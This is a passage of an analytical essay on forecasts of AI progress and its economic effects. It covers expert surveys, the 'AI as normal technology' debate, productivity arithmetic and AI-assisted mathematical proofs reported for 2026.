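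On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. By November the longest 50% horizon was about 40 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 18% of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, the longest 80% horizon was about seven hours, and AI had almost reached the experts' 2030 milestone about six months after they made the forecast.

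### Harms and benefits

Later waves suggest that panellists expect AI to have consequences within a few years whether or not it becomes general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed them in May and June about events in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. The forecast chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens, is one in four, which makes the overall chance by 2031 about 16%. Hassabis's warning of a serious security incident within roughly two years sounds more urgent, but he did not define "serious".

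Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension made the forecast look less bold, although it doesn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

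Reported cybercrime losses in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even the slow-progress forecast is more than double the 2025 figure, but losses also doubled between 2022 and 2025, and some of the rise would probably happen without further AI progress.

Wave 10, in June and July, was about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median answer of about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Earlier experiments of this kind valued search engines at about $17,500 a year, or close to $1,500 a month. The methods differ, but by this comparison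 AI in 2030 would be worth about as much to its users as search was in 2019. Economic output would not include most of that value, because people pay far less for AI than they would demand to give it up.

Experts doubted that AI progress would make people much happier. People worldwide rated their lives 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and forecasters mostly expected that average to be 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advanced.

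### What economists expect

The institute's most careful work on the economy is a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave a probability for each of the three scenarios used in LEAP, and forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario.

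The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups, but this changed the results little. People willing to spend a working day on forecasts about AI may also think AI is more important than their colleagues do, and weighting cannot correct for that.

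Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more doubtful, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. The table gives each group's median forecasts, with the forecast for the rapid scenario in brackets. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

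| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 61% (59%) | 58% (55%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 61% (60%) | 60% (54%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 62% (59%) | 58% (55%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 62% (61%) | 60% (58%) |

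The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the 2.4% of recent years, but official and private forecasters mostly expect growth to slow to about 2%, so the economists probably expect AI to add something. They don't expect more, mainly because people and firms have taken decades to make full use of earlier general-purpose technologies.

Even in the rapid scenario, five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.5% would make the economy only 4% larger. But the growth forecast covers the years up to 2029, while the scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, so for most of that period AI would not yet have those abilities.

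The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is a better test of what economists think such AI would do, because by then businesses would have had at least 15 years to adopt systems that outperform people at most tasks at no greater cost. Economists still expect growth of only 3.5%, less than the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. AI experts expect 5.3%, and the median LEAP expert, asked in Wave 10 about all advanced economies in 2050, said 5%. Because growth compounds, rapid progress would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, based on their figures.

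They expect a bigger change in work. In the rapid scenario, labour force participation falls from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. In the slow scenario, it falls to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI and put it at about 10 million jobs. In 2030, the gap between the two scenarios is 2.2 points, which is somewhat smaller than the fall in participation at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but the gap would last.

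Some of the economists' answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI outperforms every paralegal and clerk. The economists expect white-collar workers to make up about the same share of the labour force in 2030 and 2050 as they do now, but the blue-collar share to fall from 13% to 8%. AI experts and superforecasters expect the white-collar share to shrink as well, to 18% and 16%.

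### Capability or consequences

Forecasters can disagree about economic growth in 2050 because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or because they disagree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources and found that most disagreement about long-run outcomes is about the effects. Cunningham had earlier argued the opposite, that forecasters largely agree about the economic effects and differ over whether highly capable AI will arrive.

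Karger and colleagues' findings suggest that forecasters will not converge as they learn more about AI's abilities. Going by the median forecasts, an economist who learns that the rapid scenario has come true should raise her growth forecast for 2045 by one percentage point, and an AI expert by more than two. The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for 2050 in the rapid scenario, they found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%, which would put tens of millions of people out of work.

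However, separating views on capability from views on its consequences depends on how precisely the scenarios define what AI can do. The "rapid" scenario covers everything from systems slightly better than most professionals to superintelligence that designs its own factories. If one respondent pictured the weaker systems and another pictured superintelligence, their disagreement about capability would appear in the results as a disagreement about economics. A much smaller survey suggests this happens.

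### A pilot survey on faster AI research

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing by as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At the twelvefold yearly growth that Todd uses, effective compute grows by a factor of three million in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to increase more than 1,700-fold each year.

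The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI was already outperforming human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, experts said 20.5% and superforecasters 18%. Such evidence would therefore resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but both groups would still think a tripling unlikely.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The median probability for each event was more than 18% among experts and less than 0.5% among superforecasters. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their written answers partly explain why. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided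 on that. Superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such rapid change.

METR calls the results only suggestive because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts already had experience forecasting AI, and others in the field might have been more cautious.

The last period that can count runs from January 2027 to December 2028. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in 2018 to 2024. Anthropic may therefore already have been progressing close to three times as fast as in that earlier period, at least on benchmarks, so the 8% now looks too low.

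### How accurate such panels have been

The best test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of experts and superforecasters. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI's performance in tests and competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

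| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so the superforecasters made one large mistake rather than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

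The forecasters who underrated AI were too optimistic about green technology, so they do not underrate all technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which gives some support to METR's and Epoch AI's method. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

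LEAP's early forecasts have the same fault. Todd, who is on the panel, checked some of them in October 2026. He had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average panellist's, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

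The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025, LEAP's experts were much more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. The panel's forecast technically came true, but people who gave a 60% chance over 15 years must have thought a solution within 18 months unlikely.

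The results of surveys of AI researchers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for AI to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. Because an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, the 69-year difference is hard to explain except by what the words "task" and "occupation" bring to mind. LEAP's question about AGI mentions both occupations and tasks, and a different phrasing might have moved its 2050 forecast by decades.

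The panels have a better record on AI's effects. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If that share keeps growing at its rate since November 2024, it will reach 18% around the end of 2029, very close to the experts' forecast for 2030. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. There is therefore reason to move the panels' AGI dates substantially closer to the present, but no similar reason yet to correct their economic forecasts. However, the economic forecasts have only had an easy test, because nearly everyone expected little to happen so soon.

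Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The outcome will directly test Pichai's other prediction, that AGI would narrowly miss 2030.

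## The argument that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Most economists on the panels expect only modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly, because people and firms have taken decades to make full use of earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a theory of AI around this slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, however fast AI companies improve their models.

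Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant. Narayanan has compared AI's eventual importance with that of the industrial revolution, the standard Karnofsky set for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with most AI companies about how long the change will take. They also disagree about control, because they expect AI to remain a tool that people direct.

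### Four stages and their speed limits

A new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Narayanan sets them out, with a limit on each, in slides for a World Bank conference:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work before a product is usable |
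| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Safety concerns slow products most where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, since better cars can drive in more places and collect better data, but that process took more than two decades. A car company has to be fairly sure of its system before letting it onto more roads, whereas a chess program can lose a million games without harming anyone.

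Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten. A model can't learn from documents how a particular insurer handles an awkward claim, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to repeat the cycle of trial and correction in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules can stop firms from pooling what they learn.

People adopted generative AI quickly, at least as measured by the number of users. About 40% of US adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the personal computer after three years. But a PC cost far more than a chatbot, and someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. Narayanan's slides put AI's share of work hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. Assuming AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, this would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

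The main precedent for this argument is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show up in the statistics. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. On the same schedule, the gains from ChatGPT, released in 2022, would appear around 2060.

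AI will probably spread faster than that precedent suggests. Factory owners had to put up new buildings and wait for power lines, whereas most office workers already have the equipment they need to use AI. But businesses will still have to redesign work, as factories did. A law firm that drafts contracts in a tenth of the time still has to decide who checks them, how to charge for them and what its junior lawyers should do instead.

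### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan qualified this in a July 2026 conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He conceded that fast enough progress in the laboratory might break the historical pattern. He also said that AI was improving very rapidly at software engineering and AI research, though 15 months earlier he and Kapoor had thought its effect on real software engineering looked modest.

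In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They say many heads of AI companies score high on potential and low on obstacles, while defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. They want more people to take both seriously, and give medicine as an example. One side says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials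 take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials take years but ask whether regulators could make them faster, such as by doing some of the testing on computers.

This makes the obstacles partly a matter of choice, so AI adoption need not take decades as electricity's did. Reform would do little to speed up medicine before 2030, though, because a government would first have to change how drugs are tested, and developers would then have to get drugs through the new process.

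They still argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace. They also doubt that AI research will soon be automated. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Narayanan still holds that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

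A critical essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. A technology could spread like electricity for years and then behave in a way that electricity never did. This objection is strong against a forecast for 2045 but much weaker against one for 2030, because the gradual period could easily last the three remaining years.

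### Acemoglu's arithmetic

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached an even lower estimate than Narayanan and Kapoor would need. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, calculated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

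productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In the same way, a family that spends 10% of its income on heating and cuts the bill by a fifth saves 2% of its income.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would be used for 4.6% of tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 14.4%, which multiply to a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. For the share of tasks, he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20%, then assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating within the decade. The cost saving is 14.4% because AI cut labour costs by about 27% in early experiments, and labour makes up only a little over half of total costs. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* notes that US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so ten years of AI would add about as much as four months of ordinary growth.

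The formula will stay useful longer than its inputs, which are based on the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. The larger inputs below are invented, except for 34%, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of US work tasks that people can do remotely.

| Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
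| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 34% | 50% | 17% | 1.6 points |
| 44% | 50% | 22% | 2.0 points |

To double America's usual productivity growth for a decade, AI would have to halve the cost of 44% of all work, a larger share than people can do remotely. The comparison is rough because the usual growth of 2% a year also includes gains from giving workers more equipment. Doubling growth only from 2027 to 2029 would take a total gain of 6%, which AI could produce by cutting the cost of a fifth of tasks by 30%. AI may well be capable of that already, or soon.

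The 6% gain would require everyone who does those tasks to use AI by 2029, which would be hard to achieve. In a national survey of US workers, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Workers used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers used it, even among people with very similar jobs. If 40% of the relevant workers adopt AI, the 6% gain shrinks to 2.4%. In this calculation, the share of workers who use AI matters as much as what AI can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to that share.

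*Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu's result, about 0.06% a year, is far below what many other economists predict. One reason is that his formula counts savings on work people already do but leaves out new products and faster science. If AI helped chemists invent a much cheaper battery, costs would fall throughout the economy even though nobody had automated the work of people who use batteries. This omission is serious for a 2040 forecast but matters less for 2030, because few inventions made with AI's help will have gone through testing and into factories by then.

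### Explosive growth and the tasks that prevent it

Other economic models predict that AI will cause explosive growth. They start from the fact that an economy can build more machines but not more workers. Extra machines add less and less output without more workers to run them, so growth stays slow. If AI could do everything workers do, an economy could use its output to buy chips that act as extra workers, then use their output to buy still more. Suppose a dollar's worth of chips and machines produces 50 cents a year, their owners reinvest 60% of that, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The stock then grows by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1, or 20% a year. If some of the new AI workers do research, each dollar of equipment also becomes more productive, and growth keeps accelerating.

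In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive economic growth from AI, meaning growth at roughly ten times today's rate. That is about 30% a year, which would double an economy in under three years. They found this plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was warranted. In Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, investors buy computing power, greater effective compute automates more tasks, and the added output pays for more computing power.

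The weak point of that loop is any task AI can't do. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes of each hour-long appointment on paperwork and 40 minutes with the patient. An AI that did the paperwork instantly and for free would let her see one and a half times as many patients, and no improvement in the paperwork software could ever raise that figure. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *a* times as productively as before, and people move to the rest, output is multiplied by

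1 / (1 − s + s/a)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes that every task is needed in a fixed proportion.

| Share of work AI does | Twice as productive | Ten times as productive | Free and unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 34% | 1.20× | 1.44× | 1.52× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 1.98× | 9.2× | 100× |
| 100% | 2× | 10× | no limit |

Even if AI could do all remote work perfectly and for free, output would rise by only about half. But raising the share of all work that AI can do from 90% to 99% could multiply output by another factor of ten, which is why economists who agree about what AI can do today can disagree widely about the future. Explosive growth requires AI to do nearly all work, including physical work, and therefore requires very good robots.

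The remaining tasks also account for most of the cost. If AI did 34% of the work ten times more cheaply, that work would fall from 34% of costs to about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect automation to lower a task's price and people to move to work that AI can't yet do, including kinds that don't exist today.

Assuming fixed proportions understates the total because customers buy more of what gets cheap and less of what stays expensive. But it also overstates the total when workers freed from one task cannot do the other. If clerks who could not examine patients did the paperwork in the example, the clinic would see no more patients than before until it trained more doctors.

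Growth can still be very fast for a while before automation is complete. If AI went from doing none of the world's work to doing half of it for free within five years, output would double, growing 15% a year, and then growth would fall back. So a dramatic economic effect is possible in principle without AGI, but firms would have to hand over work at a speed that Narayanan and Kapoor consider implausible.

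Erdil himself does not expect full automation by 2030. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026, gives Erdil's median date as 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. The explosive-growth models therefore mostly describe what would follow from AGI and are not a reason to expect an explosion this decade.

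### Patel's objection

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that large companies were failing to use AI because it was hard to get ordinary human labour out of it, not because their managers were stodgy.

He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get AI to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and drafting essays with him. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might start no better, but she would notice what he liked and improve each week. The AI could pick up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended.

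Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to use them to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel rejected a claim he often heard, that the systems of 2025 would transform the economy more than the internet had even if AI stopped improving. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because the training data was easy enough to collect. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. His limit still leaves room for dramatic change, since losing even a tenth of office jobs would be dramatic by most people's standards.

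He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. The tax return that GPT-6 Astra drafted for OpenAI's launch was a much smaller job than the 2028 task.

In a reply under the essay, an *AI 2027* author saw an even chance that continual learning would be solved by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up research. In another, Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting. AI companies already train models in roughly this way. Models need many more examples than people and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also thought that a modest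 amount of extra training would fix Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

AI companies have tried to work around the problem by training models in advance on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called this a sign that AGI was not close, since a system that could learn on the job would not need it. He may be right about AGI, but the method could still have large effects, because a company has to teach a model Excel only once for millions of customers to benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "it's done". The approach works best for tasks that are the same everywhere, and helps least with those that depend on one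 podcaster's preferences or one office's habits.

In November 2026, Patel shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, he wrote, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's success in mathematics had persuaded him that it would soon be as good at AI research, where many results are also easy to check. He also cited METR's assessment of Anthropic.

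He still held the objection eleven days later, when he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it was "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because it still lacked basic abilities to learn. In terms of the formula at the start, he raised P(A), the chance of AGI by 2030, and left P(D|not A), the chance of dramatic impact without it, about where it was, which is almost the reverse of Pichai's forecast.

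### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

The history of electricity is a poor guide if AI differs from it in ways that matter for adoption. The three main possible differences are how quickly people have taken up AI, how AI companies are using it themselves, and how little an agent requires of the firm that uses it.

**Uptake by consumers and workers.** The number of users is a weak measure of adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but better measures have also grown quickly. AI assisted with 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025, well above the range in Narayanan's slides. If AI saves a quarter of that time, as he assumes, it raises output per hour by about 1.4%. If the share reaches 18% in 2030, as experts on the LEAP panel forecast, the gain would be about 4.5% spread over several years, which is useful but not transformative.

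Revenue is better evidence, because people who pay for AI presumably expect to get at least that much value from it. Todd's estimate of $100 billion a year for the leading developers in autumn 2026 is only about 0.1% of the world's output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by autumn 2029, or more than 2%. Spending on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades. But the 2029 figure assumes a growth rate that few industries have sustained for long, and some of today's revenue comes from firms that are only experimenting.

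AI companies face few of the usual obstacles to adopting AI. Their staff know the models well, their work is mostly code, and they have strong reasons to try new tools immediately. Anthropic already uses Claude for most of its coding. If such companies automate their own research, capabilities could improve quickly without any change in how hospitals or banks work.

AI models cannot yet replace human AI researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the published technique. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test covered only one technique, and METR's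 evidence suggests that AI can speed up research a great deal before it can replace researchers.

Even complete success at Anthropic would not show that other firms can do the same. An insurer has older software, stricter regulators and customer complaints to handle. Faster research would speed the spread of AI mainly by improving the product so that it needs less help from the people who install it.

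Electricity paid off only after factory owners rebuilt their factories, but an agent that uses a computer through the screen, as GPT-6 Astra does, can work with the software a firm already has. In the ideal case, a firm would give the agent a login and change nothing else, just as it can hire a remote employee without reorganizing.

This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it depends on how capable the agent is. A remote employee fits in easily because she learns the firm's habits, asks when she is unsure and rarely makes the same mistake twice. An agent that can't do these things needs somebody to write its instructions and check its work, so the firm does have to reorganise. Epoch AI's trial of agents on its own staff's tasks suggests that they are not yet capable enough.

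Radiology gives reason to doubt that AI capability alone is enough to replace a profession. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and says the growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI. The case is weaker evidence about general agents, because a program that reads scans does only part of a radiologist's work, while a general agent might also do the rest of the desk work.

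Adoption therefore depends partly on capability. The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply fully to a capable tool that doesn't retain what it learns. They apply much less to a system that learns a job as a person would, although it would still have to earn people's trust and obey the law. A forecaster can accept their account for the years before AGI but not for those after it.

### Common ground

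*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, came close to saying this. Two months earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two. The two sides still disagreed about the next decade. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected AI to transform the world radically, perhaps with superintelligence and factories that build things atom by atom, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth like that from earlier innovations.

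Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, which would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that AI might still fail at routine tasks in 2029, and that its economic impact would be at least as large as the internet's. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems, make AI companies more open and subject to independent audits, and ensure that governments could notice if a company was secretly letting AI improve itself. They thought that spreading useful AI through the economy was generally good.

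Their agreement about the internet supports Pichai only if "dramatic" refers to how people live and work. Narayanan notes in his slides that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, an idea that would have sounded crazy in its early days. The internet destroyed some professions and changed nearly all the others, but its effect on productivity was small, and all of this took a few decades.

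## What AI had changed by the end of 2026

If the pace of change depends on adoption, AI should so far have had the most effect in fields where people can use a result without trials, new rules or a reorganisation. Mathematics is one such field, because a proof only needs to be checked, and a computer can do that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime is a whole number above one that nothing divides except one and itself. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer further along. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up those shares gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*, which mathematicians write as li(*x*). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that limits how far the true count, *N*(*x*), can stray from this estimate. In one form it states that, for every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

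|N(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, and the hypothesis allows an error of up to 1.1 million. Computers can confirm any finite number of such cases, but only a proof covers them all.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, rather than in an ordinary paper. It was 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they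 confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for the library, then ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

AI clearly contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians had failed for 167 years without it. But Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's run of results reflects both his skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power. Few people expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected one in 2035, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky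 noted in a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them could explain why. Alpöge said that a version of the proof in ordinary language would run to 60,000 pages, after first joking that it would exceed 250,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Five days after the proof's release, a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut its Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked both versions and found no errors. He has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but acknowledges in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that it still relies on thirteen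 statements it does not prove.

The practical consequences are slight. Many theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop that condition. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for primes that was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalised version of the hypothesis held. Alpöge proved that version too, but programmers already had other reliable tests, so their software will not change.

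### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

OpenAI's October proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory changes even less for the scientists who use that theory. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe the three fundamental forces other than gravity. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that physicists apply it through thoroughly tested approximations and simulations. Nobody had shown that the exact theory behind the approximations satisfies a consistent set of axioms. OpenAI's models proved this for a version that contains the carriers of the strong nuclear force but no matter. That is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, was still open in late November.

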